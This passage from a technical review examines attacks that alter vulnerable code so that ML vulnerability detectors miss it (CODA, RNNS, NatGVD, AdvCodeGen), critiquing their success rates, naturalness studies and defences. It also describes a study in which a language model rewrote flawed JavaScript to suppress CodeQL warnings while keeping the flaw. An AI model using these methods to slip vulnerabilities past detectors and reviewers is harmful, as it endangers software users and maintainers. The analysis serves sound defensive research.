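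| Vulnerability detector | Accuracy before attack | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63.76% | 33.72% | 53.62% | 89.58% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.65% | 37.40% | 76.95% | 94.72% |
| CodeT5 | 63.83% | 84.32% | 82.69% | 98.87% |

As in the ALERT study, these rates count both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms, so they are not evasion rates. ALERT's first two figures match those in Yang and colleagues' paper to the second decimal place, which suggests that Tian and colleagues reused them instead of rerunning the attack. This hardly affects the comparison, because Zhang, Ma and colleagues got similar results when they reran ALERT.

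The detectors' low accuracy matters more. Of the five tasks, CODA succeeded most often against CodeBERT on the two where the model was least accurate, vulnerability detection (89.58% of cases) and defect classification (95.18%). On the two where CodeBERT was at least 96% accurate, CODA succeeded in 44.65% and 56.74% of cases. This fits ALERT's results, where weak detectors were much easier to fool.

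A later test of CODA was far less favourable. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its attack with four earlier ones, including CODA, ALERT and CARROT, on two sets of vulnerable functions, one of them the data used here. The earlier attacks typically succeeded less than 40% of the time. Jung and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it made the detector classify a vulnerable function as safe, and they removed near-duplicates from the test set, so lower figures are not surprising. They also describe CODA as inserting dead code, which is not one of its rules, so they may have tested something different from the published method. Even so, their results are a reason not to treat CODA's success rates of 90% and above as typical.

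Averaged over the five tasks, CODA queried the CodeBERT models 78.58% less often than ALERT and 65.73% less often than CARROT. It made 75.31% fewer queries than ALERT on GraphCodeBERT and 70.09% fewer on CodeT5. The whole set of tests took about 197 hours with CODA, 291 with CARROT and 375 with ALERT.

### Why the choice of reference programs matters

Tian and colleagues also removed parts of CODA one at a time. These are the average success rates against CodeBERT over all five tasks:

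| Version of CODA | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 73.04% |
| Structural rules chosen at random | 63.08% |
| No structural changes | 62.73% |
| No renaming | 35.14% |
| Reference programs chosen at random | 30.83% |

When CODA's reference programs are chosen at random, it still borrows human-written names and structures, but its success rate falls by more than half, to below ALERT's average of 38.48%. Most of CODA's success therefore depends on using reference programs that resemble the target and belong to the class the attacker wants. The effect is similar but smaller for structural edits, which add about ten percentage points when CODA bases them on the reference programs and almost nothing when it picks the rules at random.

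CODA chooses names because they are common in functions that the detector classifies as safe. Developers do not choose names for that reason, so CODA's success rate does not estimate how often ordinary code would mislead the detector. The same limit applies to any attack that searches for failures.

Adversarial training on CODA's examples only partly helped the vulnerability detectors. Tian and colleagues attacked one half of the test functions, added the resulting examples to the training data, and tested the retrained detectors on adversarial examples made from the other half. Retraining corrected 38.82% of the errors that CODA had caused in the CodeBERT detector, 34.02% in GraphCodeBERT and 52.54% in CodeT5, compared with an average of 73.95% over all tasks.

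In the same experiment, a CodeBERT detector trained on ALERT's examples corrected only 26.27% of the errors caused by ALERT, while Yang and colleagues had reported 88.11%. The number of examples may explain much of the gap, because Yang and colleagues altered functions from the whole training set of 21,854, whereas this experiment used half of the test set, or 1,366 functions.

### What the programmers' ratings cover

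Du and colleagues compared five attacks and found that those with high success rates often produced less natural code. CODA seems to avoid this trade-off. In Tian and colleagues' user study, examples from CODA and ALERT both scored about 4.50 out of 5 for naturalness, while CARROT's scored 2.94.

Four programmers, each with a computer science degree and at least five years of experience, rated 450 pairs of snippets. The pairs came from applying the three attacks to ten programs for each of the 15 models. The study copied the design of ALERT's study, including its single score for both naturalness and preserved meaning.

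The four raters agreed that CARROT's code was less natural, which is good evidence that CODA's edits look more natural than unrestricted renaming and dead code. The evidence is weaker for vulnerability detectors, because they account for only 90 of the 450 pairs, CODA made only 30 of those, and the published scores combine all five tasks. ALERT also scored higher here than the 3.95 it received in its own study, so a score of 4.50 is meaningful only for this group of raters and programs.

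The raters also judged isolated snippets, so they could see whether a name suited the lines around it. Unlike a maintainer reviewing a patch, they could not tell whether the rest of the project used a different name for the same thing.

### Searching for names near one another

RNNS, the attack by Zhang, Ma and colleagues that beat ALERT on the same data, also borrows names from real code, but it does so regardless of how the model classifies the programs they come from. It collects every variable name in the dataset and represents each as a vector. It then tries 16 fixed names in place of each variable in the target program and begins the attack with the variable for which the model's output varies most.

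For that variable, RNNS repeatedly predicts where in the space of vectors a better name might lie. If E(s) is the vector of name s, and the latest successful step went from s_old to s_new, it updates a running average of its movement, m, and picks a new search point e:

m ← 0.8m + 0.2(E(s_new) − E(s_old))

e = E(s_new) + m.

If moving in one direction has lowered the model's confidence, RNNS looks further in that direction. It tries the 60 allowed names nearest to e on the model and repeats this for up to six rounds. Against the CodeBERT vulnerability detector, it needed an average of 588 queries, compared with about 1,080 for ALERT.

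Zhang, Ma and colleagues judged the names by their length and by how many variables changed. On that detector, RNNS's new names averaged 5.44 characters, against 4.64 for the names they replaced, while MHM's averaged 9.59. Length is a weak test of naturalness, because a short name can still look out of place. In their example, a short Java program reads two numbers into `a` and `b`, and RNNS renames `b` to `h`. The new name is as short as the old one and as common in real code, but a reader may wonder why `h` follows `a`.

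### Whether a name from real code fits its new place

A name taken from real code was acceptable in the program it came from, but it can look strange in another. MHM, for example, named a buffer `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The prefix `qmp` is the abbreviation for QEMU's control protocol, so the name very probably came from QEMU's code, where it would look ordinary.

Less extreme names can also break a project's conventions. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) built a tool that learns from a project's existing code to suggest names. They held that naturalness has to be measured against a particular codebase. In the Java projects they studied, an average of only 14.8% of variable names were shared across projects. They also found comments on naming in 24% of 169 code reviews at Microsoft. In one review, a reviewer objected to the parameters `res` and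 `str`, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Both rejected names are common abbreviations that many other teams would have accepted.

Names from other projects are of some use, however. When Allamanis and colleagues let their tool learn from other projects as well, its suggestions for variable names improved by about 3%. A name can also be natural without matching the original. In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) asked students and professional developers to name things in short programming scenarios, and the median chance that two of them would choose the same name was 6.9%. A replication, *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024), found 6.0%. Yet most developers usually understood a name that someone else had chosen.

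Those participants, however, knew what they were naming. CODA and RNNS take a name that somebody chose for one variable and give it to another, and similar vectors do not guarantee a similar purpose. The name may also have been a poor choice for the first variable. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) describes an experiment with six functions from real libraries, in which the developers' own names could mislead readers more than `a`, `b` and `c` did.

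Structural edits raise a similar problem because CODA handles each occurrence independently. One function can have `i++` in one loop and `j += 1` in the next. Both forms are common in real code, and the mixture may even match their frequencies in the reference programs, but a developer who always writes `i++` would notice the difference. Tian and colleagues assume that replacing a structure with an equivalent one does not affect naturalness, and did not have raters score these edits separately.

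CODA uses reference programs similar to the target, which may reduce these problems because similar functions could often come from the same project. Tian and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Limiting the reference programs to the target's own project would show how much of CODA's success depends on names and coding habits from other projects.

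## The NatGVD attack, which restructures conditions and loops

NatGVD changes a function's structure but keeps its names. It converts loops and rearranges `if` statements, as CODA does, but borrows nothing from other programs. Rath and colleagues designed it to attack detectors that turn code into a graph. They chose its rules by hand, looking for edits that would change the graph without making a reviewer suspicious.

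Researchers still build graph-based detectors, although language models now dominate the field. *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that its graph network performs almost as well as language models while using fewer computing resources.

### Why renaming may leave a graph unchanged

Renaming does not change the edges of a code graph, and for some detectors it does not change the graph at all. *Pre-Model Representation Failures in GNN-Based Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) shows this on a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Renaming the contract, its functions and its variables and adding dead code did not change the output of the detector's graph-building tool, so new names cannot change the prediction of a model that receives only this graph.

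But the nodes, the pieces of code that the edges connect, usually carry information too. *Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) explains that a graph network takes in a list of features for each node as well as the edges. If those features include names, renaming can greatly affect the network's predictions. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) describes a classifier that works from the graphs of Android apps. One version used names as node labels, and renaming the identifiers in each app changed 70% of its predictions.

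The three graph networks that Rath and colleagues attacked, Devign, ReVeal and ReGVD, also use some of the code's text. Devign and ReVeal compute a vector for each node from its code, and ReGVD gets its node features from GraphCodeBERT. Katoh, Pei and Xie add in *AdVul* that ReGVD treats a function as a flat sequence of tokens, from which its network learns the structure. Renaming could therefore affect all three detectors. Rath and colleagues left it out because it changes neither control flow nor data flow, but they did not test whether it affects these detectors.

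### The attacker and the rules

The attacker wants to get a function with a known flaw past a graph-based detector and human reviewers, by submitting a pull request or working as a developer inside a company. The attacker knows that the detector uses graphs but sees only its verdict, "vulnerable" or "safe". Unlike ALERT, NatGVD doesn't need confidence scores, because it produces many variants of the function and tests each one.

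Rath and colleagues also assume that the defender can find dead code, either with analysis tools or by reading the program. They therefore exclude it, even though it can change the graph. They also exclude blocks wrapped in `if (true)` and pointless additions such as `+ (x * 0)`, which a reviewer would notice and an automatic code checker might flag. These rules remain:

| Rule | What changes | Main effect on the graph |
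|---|---|---|
| Assignment splitting | A long calculation becomes several steps with temporary variables | Data flow |
| Compound assignment splitting | `k += 3` becomes `k = k + 3` | Syntax tree |
| Loop conversion | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, or the reverse | Small change in data flow |
| Condition negation | An `if` condition gets a "not" and the two branches swap places | Control flow |
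| Condition splitting | An `if` with "and" or "or" becomes several `if` statements | Control flow and data flow |
| Condition reordering | `a >= b` becomes `b <= a` | Syntax tree |

A harmless function that works out a delivery charge shows what condition negation does:

```c
/* original */
int delivery_charge(int order_value) {
    if (order_value >= 50) {
        return 0;
    } else {
        return 5;
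    }
}

/* condition negated */
int delivery_charge(int order_value) {
    if (!(order_value >= 50)) {
        return 5;
    } else {
        return 0;
    }
}
```

Both versions return the same charge for every order. Rath and colleagues negated a condition in a QEMU function and swapped its branches. The edit added two nodes to the syntax tree and moved some nodes of the graph farther apart.

The rules predate NatGVD. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) reviewed 28 publications that transform code in this way, nine of which converted `for` loops to `while` loops. Rath and colleagues' contribution was to select rules specifically for graph-based vulnerability detectors.

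### Checking that an edit is safe

NatGVD parses each function with Clang, a C compiler, and skips any that Clang can't parse. It then searches the syntax tree for places where each rule could apply, and makes an edit only where it would preserve the program's behaviour.

The condition `f() < x` fails this check for reordering, because swapping its sides to get `x > f()` can change the result. Suppose `x` is 5, and `f` sets `x` to 10 and returns 7. If the program evaluates the left side first, `f() < x` compares 7 with 10 and is true, while `x > f()` compares 5 with 7 and is false. (C does not fix the order of evaluation, so the result can also depend on the compiler.) NatGVD therefore doesn't reorder conditions that contain function calls or assignments. It can still negate them, because the program evaluates the same expression.

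Published transformations often get such cases wrong. Hort and colleagues took 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations from four earlier publications, applied them to functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, and checked up to 20 results for each by hand. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what a function did. One tool, for example, moved a variable's declaration into a loop even though a later loop also used the variable.

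Rath and colleagues also found that all the variants from the FFmpeg and QEMU data compiled. Two of the researchers compared 100 randomly chosen variants with the originals and found no change in behaviour. Neither check involved running the code or triggering the flaw, and finding no errors in 100 variants is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Even a few errors could matter, because a faulty edit might accidentally remove the flaw. The study would then count the attack as successful even though the detector was right to call the code safe.

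### Evasion rates on five detectors

The tests used only true positives, meaning vulnerable functions that the detector had correctly reported before the attack. These figures are therefore evasion rates, unlike the success rates for ALERT and CODA. The three graph networks used the same FFmpeg and QEMU functions as the earlier studies. This dataset is called Devign, which is also the name of one of the detectors. The other two detectors used Big-Vul, a collection of about 10,000 vulnerable and 177,000 safe functions from 348 GitHub projects.

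| Detector | Type | Data | One edit | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Graph network | Devign | 17.73% | 33.33% |
| ReVeal | Graph network | Devign | 39.34% | 53.04% |
| ReGVD | Graph network | Devign | 27.71% | 36.02% |
| UniXcoder | Language model, pre-trained with syntax trees | Big-Vul | 7.30% | 13.48% |
| LineVul | Language model, text only | Big-Vul | 1.81% | 2.07% |

The last column adds variants that combine two rules or apply one rule throughout the function. Most of the increase on ReVeal came from pairs of rules, which reached 51.99% without the other variants.

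Condition negation was the most consistent rule. It hid 49.15% of the flaws from ReVeal, 29.91% from ReGVD and 16.56% from Devign, counting only functions where the rule applied. But ReVeal also missed 41.67% of flaws after NatGVD replaced an expression like `k += 3` with `k = k + 3`, which barely changes the graph. This suggests that almost any edit can change ReVeal's prediction, so its high evasion rate is weak evidence that it is vulnerable to restructured control flow in particular.

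Depending on the detector, the rules could change only 30.8% to 62.82% of the functions it had reported. Rath and colleagues do not say whether the evasion rates count the remaining functions as failed attacks. If the rates leave them out, the 53.04% evasion rate on ReVeal corresponds to at most a third of all the flaws it had found.

### Many variants, one success

An attack on a function counts as successful if any of its variants evades the detector. In the UniXcoder test, NatGVD turned 178 functions into 1,881 variants with single edits and 26,947 with combined or repeated edits, about 162 per function in total. The published evasion rates correspond to 13 of the 178 functions evading detection with single edits and 24 with all variants.

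If each variant had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a flaw, about 15% of the flaws would be hidden after 162 independent tries. Variants of the same function are not independent, but a rate of 13.48% is possible even if a typical variant has almost no effect.

Katoh and colleagues tested ReGVD with harmless edits such as extra brackets, blank lines, unused variables and reordered comparisons. A single random edit lowered its accuracy from 59.22% by less than 0.3 percentage points. When they searched for the most damaging edits instead, they fooled it on up to 67.5% of programs, with fewer than two edits on average. Accuracy understates the effect of random edits, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out, but the gap between random and chosen edits is still very large.

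Producing all the UniXcoder variants took about six minutes, but testing them would be harder in practice. An attacker with a private copy of the detector could try every variant unnoticed. An attacker without one might have to submit the variants to the project, where maintainers would probably notice 162 versions of the same function.

Applying a rule throughout a function often made the attack weaker. For example, converting one `for` loop hid 37.29% of flaws from ReVeal, while converting all of them hid 26.92%. Rath and colleagues conclude that a skilled attacker would prefer single edits. However, single edits may do better partly because they allow more tries. A function with five suitable loops has five variants with one loop converted, but only one with all five converted. The two rates also cover different functions, because only some functions have several places where a rule applies.

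A single edit can also make code look less natural by leaving one `while` loop among several `for` loops that do the same kind of job, an inconsistency CODA can produce too. Rath and colleagues suggest that an attacker might repeat an edit throughout a function to keep its style consistent, which could help it pass human review. In these tests, however, the more consistent version was often less effective.

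### Whether graphs make a detector easier to fool

Rath and colleagues infer from their results that detectors without graphs may be more robust. The evidence for this is weak, because the three graph networks used one dataset and the two language models used another. Text-based detectors also do badly on the Devign data. When Hort and colleagues tested two of them with the 16 transformations that had passed their manual check, the predictions changed in 49% of cases. Imgrund and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion to Rath and colleagues, finding that graph networks depended less than text-based models on superficial features such as coding style and names.

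LineVul's evasion rate of about 2% also makes it look more robust than it is, because Rath and colleagues counted only missed flaws, not false alarms. When Katoh and colleagues attacked LineVul, it missed only 8 of 100 vulnerable programs but wrongly reported 76 of 100 safe ones as vulnerable. It seems more likely to flag code as vulnerable after the code has been edited.

### Voting, retraining and standardising the code

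Rath and colleagues tested two defences. One was an ensemble that combined the three graph networks and reported the majority verdict. Of 13,870 variants that had evaded at least one of the networks, 16.88% also evaded the ensemble. They compare this with the evasion rates of 33.33% to 53.04% for the separate detectors, but those rates count functions with at least one successful variant, while 16.88% is a share of variants. A function with a hundred variants could easily have one that evades the ensemble. The ensemble also raised 55.9% more false alarms than ReGVD alone.

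The other defence was adversarial training. Rath and colleagues took 400 vulnerable functions that ReGVD had detected and set aside 40 for testing. They made 24,835 variants of the other 360 and added them to the training data in stages. Once they had added 85% of the variants, the evasion rate on the test functions had fallen from 47.5% (19 of 40) to 7.5% (3 of 40). The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test set was so small.

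The retrained detector may also have become more likely to label any function vulnerable. All the added variants came from vulnerable functions, and they nearly doubled the training set, from 21,854 functions to 42,963. Since about 46% of the functions in the Devign dataset are vulnerable, this would have raised the vulnerable share to more than 70%. A detector trained on such data could miss fewer flaws simply by flagging more functions. Rath and colleagues do not report how the retrained detector performed on safe functions.

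They also did not test it against edits outside their own rules. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, trained six text-based detectors on one kind of edit at a time. The detectors recovered about two thirds of the performance they had lost to that kind of edit, but did worse on other kinds than without the extra training. Graph networks may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that training on NatGVD's variants would protect a detector against other attacks.

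A defender could also convert all code to a standard form before passing it to the detector. A tool that wrote every loop as a `while` loop and every comparison in the same direction would undo the edits made by two of NatGVD's rules. Imgrund and colleagues tried this approach with language models, and it was the most effective of the three remedies they tested for reliance on superficial features. Rath and colleagues assume a defender who can find dead code but does not standardise the rest, so NatGVD has not been tested against the preprocessing tools most likely to undo its edits.

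### Longer and more complex code

Rath and colleagues found that the attack increased the number of lines by 100.116% on average and cyclomatic complexity by 133.436%. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and is roughly the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. A function with nine decisions has a complexity of 10, and an increase of 133% would raise it to about 23.

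These averages can't describe typical single edits, most of which change fewer than 100 characters on average. Negating a condition, converting a loop or splitting an assignment adds no decisions. Of the rules in the table, only condition splitting can add any, mainly when it copies the code under an "or" condition and that code contains decisions. Rath and colleagues do not say which variants they averaged. Variants with combined or repeated edits outnumbered single-rule variants by about 14 to 1 in the UniXcoder test, so they could dominate the averages. A few functions with very long conditional blocks might also have raised the averages.

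The measurements may include changes that the attacks did not make. In the same comparison, ALERT and MHM increase the number of lines by about 3%, although renaming variables adds no lines. Reformatting could explain the extra lines, but not the large rise in complexity.

Rath and colleagues present NatGVD's larger structural changes as evidence that it can succeed more often than ALERT and MHM, but they did not run either of those attacks on the five detectors. The extra code could also mislead a detector in ways that have little to do with the code's graph. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* that changing simple measurements of a program shifted language models' predictions about whether it was vulnerable. A detector that treats long or complicated functions differently might change its prediction just because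 the function has grown.

The evasion rates for single edits are the better guide to how well a natural-looking attack would work. Reviewers would have many reasons to object to code that has doubled in length, especially if much of it is duplicated. Rath and colleagues call condition splitting the riskiest rule for this reason, and suggest excluding conditions with long blocks of code.

### What the ten participants judged

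To check whether the edits looked natural, Rath and colleagues asked ten people with a background in computer science or software engineering. Nine were students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Four had worked as professional developers, and six were experienced security researchers. The participants saw each rule with a short example and answered whether it looked natural and whether they would write code that way.

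All ten found the rules natural and said such code would not look strange in a project. Four would not split conditions or turn a `while` loop into a `for` loop themselves, but had seen others do so. One would not split assignments but thought some beginners might.

Some of the examples are odd even so. One takes this line:

```c
val = ((cbp >> (5 - i)) & 1);
```

NatGVD turns it into four lines with variables called `temp_0`, `temp_1` and `temp_2`. In another example, NatGVD changes `while(i < 10)` to `for(;i < 10;)` but leaves `i++` in the loop body, so the new loop has none of the usual advantages of a `for` loop.

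The participants judged the rules on fragments of a few lines and never saw a complete function that had fooled a detector. A split condition can look harmless around one short statement but much worse when it duplicates 40 lines. The study also included no unaltered code, and the participants knew which edit each example was meant to show. Reviewers in a real project wouldn't be told this, and would have to decide whether to accept the change. A stronger test would give reviewers complete functions, some altered by NatGVD and some untouched, and ask them to review each one as a pull request.

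## The AdvCodeGen framework, in which a language model rewrites the function

In AdvCodeGen, a language model writes the altered code. NatGVD's fixed rules give new variables names like `temp_0`. A language model is trained on developers' code, so it could name each variable after what it holds and make the same kind of edit differently in different functions. Jung and colleagues, who built AdvCodeGen, argue that edits made by fixed rules vary too little to resemble the differences found in real code.

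However, a model is less predictable than a rule. A well-built rule changes only what its designers intended, while a model writes new code and may alter any part of the passage it receives, including the flaw.

### Nineteen kinds of change

AdvCodeGen does not let the model choose its own edits. It parses a vulnerable function into a syntax tree, finds the places where one of its 19 rules could apply, and picks a suitable rule at random for each. It then describes the change to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which writes the new code. The rules fall into four groups:

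- Six rules change control statements, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or an `if` into a `switch`.
- Four rules add a layer of nesting, such as an `if` whose condition is always true.
- Four rules change names and types, or store a result in a temporary variable.
- Five rules change calculations by adding brackets, reordering terms, or multiplying a value by 2 and then by a half.

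Some of these edits would look odd whoever wrote them. NatGVD excludes always-true conditions and pointless arithmetic, but AdvCodeGen uses both.

At least two of the rules can also change what a program does. Jung and colleagues illustrate one of the nesting rules with this example, laid out here over several lines:

```c
/* original */
switch (x) {
    case 1: foo();
}

/* altered */
switch (x) {
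    case 0: ;
    case 1: foo();
}
```

In C, a `case` without a `break` runs on into the next one, so when `x` is 0, the altered version calls `foo`, while the original does nothing. The rule that turns an `if` into a `switch` can also change what the code does, because an `if` treats any nonzero value as true and the new `switch` accepts only 1. A capable model might correct such mistakes, which a simple rewriting tool could not do.

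### What the validation stage checks

AdvCodeGen checks each rewrite for syntax errors with a parser called Tree-sitter. It discards or regenerates code that has errors and sends the rest to the detector. If the detector still reports the vulnerability, AdvCodeGen tries other edits, up to a set limit.

This check is weak because grammatical code can still fail to compile, for instance if it uses an undeclared variable. The loop doesn't compile the code, run it or check that the flaw is still there. To keep the code's behaviour unchanged, AdvCodeGen relies on its rules and its instructions to the model.

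Jung and colleagues did test compilation and behaviour, but on different programs, because their vulnerability datasets have no unit tests. They used 160 short C++ exercises from a benchmark called HumanEval-X and applied up to four edits in a row:

| Edits applied | Programs that compiled | Programs that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| 2 | 157 of 160 | 147 of 160 |
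| 3 | 152 of 160 | 145 of 160 |
| 4 | 153 of 160 | 149 of 160 |

The paper gives the average pass rate as 91.88%, but this is the rate for two edits, and the four results average 93.9%. More programs passed after four edits than after three. If each edit started from the result of the previous one, the model must have repaired at least four broken programs. This suggests that it might also repair a security flaw, which the attack needs to leave in place.

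Jung and colleagues report no test of AdvCodeGen with the validation stage removed, so its contribution is unknown.

### Results on six detectors

The success rates below are evasion rates. Jung and colleagues trained six models as detectors and compared AdvCodeGen with two simpler uses of a language model. In one, they asked the language model to transform the code, without mentioning an attack, and in the other they asked it to evade a vulnerability detector.

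| Detector | BigVul, AdvCodeGen | BigVul, plain rewriting | Devign, AdvCodeGen | Devign, plain rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 72.33% | 50.00% | 44.16% | 22.93% |
| CodeBERT | 67.82% | 48.40% | 29.15% or 18.88% | 2.90% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 14.37% | 13.14% | 36.30% | 30.00% |
| UniXcoder | 72.09% | 49.27% | 27.56% | 9.57% |
| StarCoder2 | 81.51% | 55.56% | 52.91% | 40.35% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 65.92% | 49.69% | 60.25% | 28.45% |

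Jung and colleagues give two figures for CodeBERT on Devign, and their overall average of 51.18% is consistent with the lower one. Plain rewriting averaged 33.94%, and asking the model to evade a detector lowered the average to 30.21%. The four older attacks averaged between 11% and 17%.

The attack hid more of BigVul's vulnerable functions from CodeT5 than from StarCoder2, even though StarCoder2 had the highest evasion rate. CodeT5 found 88.82% of the vulnerable functions before the attack, and 72.33% of those then evaded it, or about 64% of all the vulnerable functions. StarCoder2 had found only 64.17%, so its evasion rate of 81.51% amounts to about 52% of the total.

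ALERT did better than AdvCodeGen against GraphCodeBERT, at 52.07% on BigVul and 40.02% on Devign. Jung and colleagues suggest that this detector's data-flow input protects it against structural edits but not renaming. However, GraphCodeBERT found only 45% of the flaws in BigVul before any attack, so it is a poor example of a robust detector.

It is also unclear how much the language model adds. Jung and colleagues wrote a second version of the 19 rules that edits the syntax tree directly. The model's rewrites varied more in length than those from the syntax-tree version, but not in complexity. They do not report how often the second version fooled the detectors, and that comparison would have shown whether the success came from the model or from the rules.

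### When the rewrite removes the flaw

As with a faulty NatGVD edit, a rewrite that repairs the flaw would wrongly count as a successful attack. This harmless function shows how easily that can happen:

```c
/* original: reads one element too many */
int sum_scores(const int *scores, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
        sum += scores[i];
    }
    return sum;
}

/* rewritten: the flaw has gone */
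int sum_scores(const int *scores, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < n) {
        sum += scores[i];
        i++;
    }
    return sum;
}
```

The new loop changes the original as requested and looks faithful to it, but it also replaces `<=` with `<`. Developers nearly always write such a loop with `<`, so a model is likely to do the same. The model is used because it knows what ordinary code looks like, but here that knowledge undermines the test.

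Even a correctly applied rule can remove a flaw. Suppose a program checks that `x + y` isn't greater than 100, where `x` and `y` are 32-bit unsigned integers. If `x` is 4,294,967,290 and `y` is 10, the sum is too large to store and wraps round to 4, so the check wrongly passes. AdvCodeGen's rule that multiplies `x` by 2.0 and then by 0.5 turns the calculation into floating-point arithmetic, which can hold the true sum, so the overflow no longer occurs and the check correctly rejects these values.

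There is good evidence that language models often change a program's behaviour by accident when they rewrite it. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up Python programs, and to return a program unchanged if they could not edit it safely. They then ran both versions on 1,000 or 2,000 automatically generated inputs and compared the outputs. Between 19% and 35% of the rewrites behaved differently, depending on the model. GPT-4o, the larger relative of the model in AdvCodeGen, had the lowest rate, at 18.58%.

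About 21% of these faulty rewrites still passed all of the original programs' tests. The share was similar for HumanEval, the Python benchmark on which HumanEval-X is based, so AdvCodeGen's pass rates may overstate how many of its rewrites are correct. The tests in a dataset with 21 per program caught no more of the errors than those in a dataset with three per program.

These six models are no longer current, but the problem remains. *RefactorAssist* (2026) reports median pass rates of about 74% for models' refactorings of methods and classes, and finds that stronger models make fewer errors but still make some. Fixed rules can also go wrong, as Hort and colleagues showed, but a faulty rule tends to fail the same way each time, so researchers can find and correct it. A model's mistakes can differ from one function to the next, so researchers have to check every rewrite.

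### How invalid rewrites inflate a success rate

Suppose a detector flags 100 vulnerable functions. A language model rewrites them all, and the detector classifies 60 of the rewritten versions as safe. Without further checks, the attack success rate is 60%.

Now suppose that 20 of the rewrites no longer contain the flaw, and that the detector labels 18 of them safe. Then only 42 of the 60 apparent misses are real, and the success rate on the 80 valid rewrites is 52.5%.

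In general, let q be the share of rewrites that have lost the flaw, c the share of those that the detector calls safe, and s the true success rate on valid rewrites. The reported rate r is then

r = (1 − q)s + qc, which gives s = (r − qc) / (1 − q).

The distortion is worst for good detectors. If the detector in the example missed only 5% of the valid rewrites, the reported rate would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, more than four times the true rate.

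Repeated attempts make the problem even worse, because the attack continues until the detector labels the function safe, and a repaired function is likely to get that label. Even if the detector were perfect, a model might have a 10% chance of removing the flaw each time it rewrote a function. After four independent attempts, the attack would then appear to succeed on 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of the functions, although the detector had made no mistakes.

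AdvCodeGen's own figures allow a rough correction. After four edits, 11 of the 160 test programs (6.9%) failed their tests. If the same share of the attacked functions had lost their flaws, and the detectors had called all of these safe, StarCoder2's rate of 81.51% would fall only to about 80%, and GraphCodeBERT's 14.37% to about 8%. Errors on this scale can't explain the highest rates. But the test programs were short exercises that weren't written to contain security flaws, so they don't show how often the model repairs one.

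The results don't settle whether AdvCodeGen's rewrites fool the detectors or repair the flaws. ALERT and CODA did best against inaccurate detectors, while AdvCodeGen did better on BigVul, where most of the detectors were about 99% accurate, than on Devign. Repairs would have this effect, because an accurate detector is more likely to recognise repaired code as safe. The detectors could also have learned superficial patterns in the BigVul code that any rewriting disturbs. CodeT5 missed 54% of the flaws in BigVul after an edit that was only supposed to add brackets, which supports the second explanation. Checking a sample of the successful rewrites by hand would help to settle the question.

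Repaired functions could also spoil adversarial training. Jung and colleagues retrained three detectors on AdvCodeGen's successful examples, and CodeBERT's accuracy on a held-out tenth of them rose from 37.21% to 97.73%. But if some of these functions were safe, the detector learned to report safe code as vulnerable, and the test counted those reports as correct.

### Keeping the flaw in the rewritten code

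In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) showed that a language model can rewrite vulnerable code without removing the vulnerability, which they confirmed by checking every rewrite by hand. They targeted CodeQL, a widely used tool that looks for flaws with hand-written rules instead of a trained model. It traces untrusted input through a program to dangerous operations, such as opening a file.

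Cao and colleagues took 172 such paths from real JavaScript packages and had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a function on each path three times. The model had to keep the flaw and the function's interface, avoid obvious obfuscation and give a plausible maintenance reason for the change. One researcher then traced the input through all 514 valid rewrites, and a second rechecked every rewrite that had removed CodeQL's warning and a tenth of the rest. All 514 still had the flaw. For each rewrite that had removed the warning, the researchers also reversed only the change they thought was responsible and confirmed that the warning came back.

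For 26.2% of the paths, at least one rewrite suppressed the warning. As a control, the same model refactored the same functions without information about the warning. None of those 516 rewrites suppressed it, even though they changed a median of 14 lines, compared with three for the successful attacks. Ordinary refactoring did not hide flaws from CodeQL, whereas plain rewriting seemed to hide about a third of the flaws from the trained detectors in Jung and colleagues' study. Trained detectors may be that much more fragile, but only Cao and colleagues verified that the flaws remained after rewriting.

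The clean record may be partly due to the newer model, the small edits and the explicit instruction to keep a flaw whose location the model had been given. The judgement that all the rewrites looked natural is weaker evidence, because the researchers made it themselves and knew which rewrites had succeeded.

Manual checks take time, and other researchers have automated parts of them. *Combining LLM and Dynamic Analysis for Universal Testing* (2026) describes a method that runs the model's variants and discards any whose behaviour differs from the original's when it should not. After each edit, Zhu and colleagues replay an input that triggers the flaw.

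*Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reverses AdvCodeGen's division of labour. In its system, AntiAgent, a language model reads the surrounding code and decides which rule fits, if any, and the rule then makes the edit. The model writes no code, so it cannot accidentally fix the vulnerability. But the edits are limited to what the rules allow, which loses much of the variety that made a language model attractive.

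### Realism evidence in three attacks from 2026

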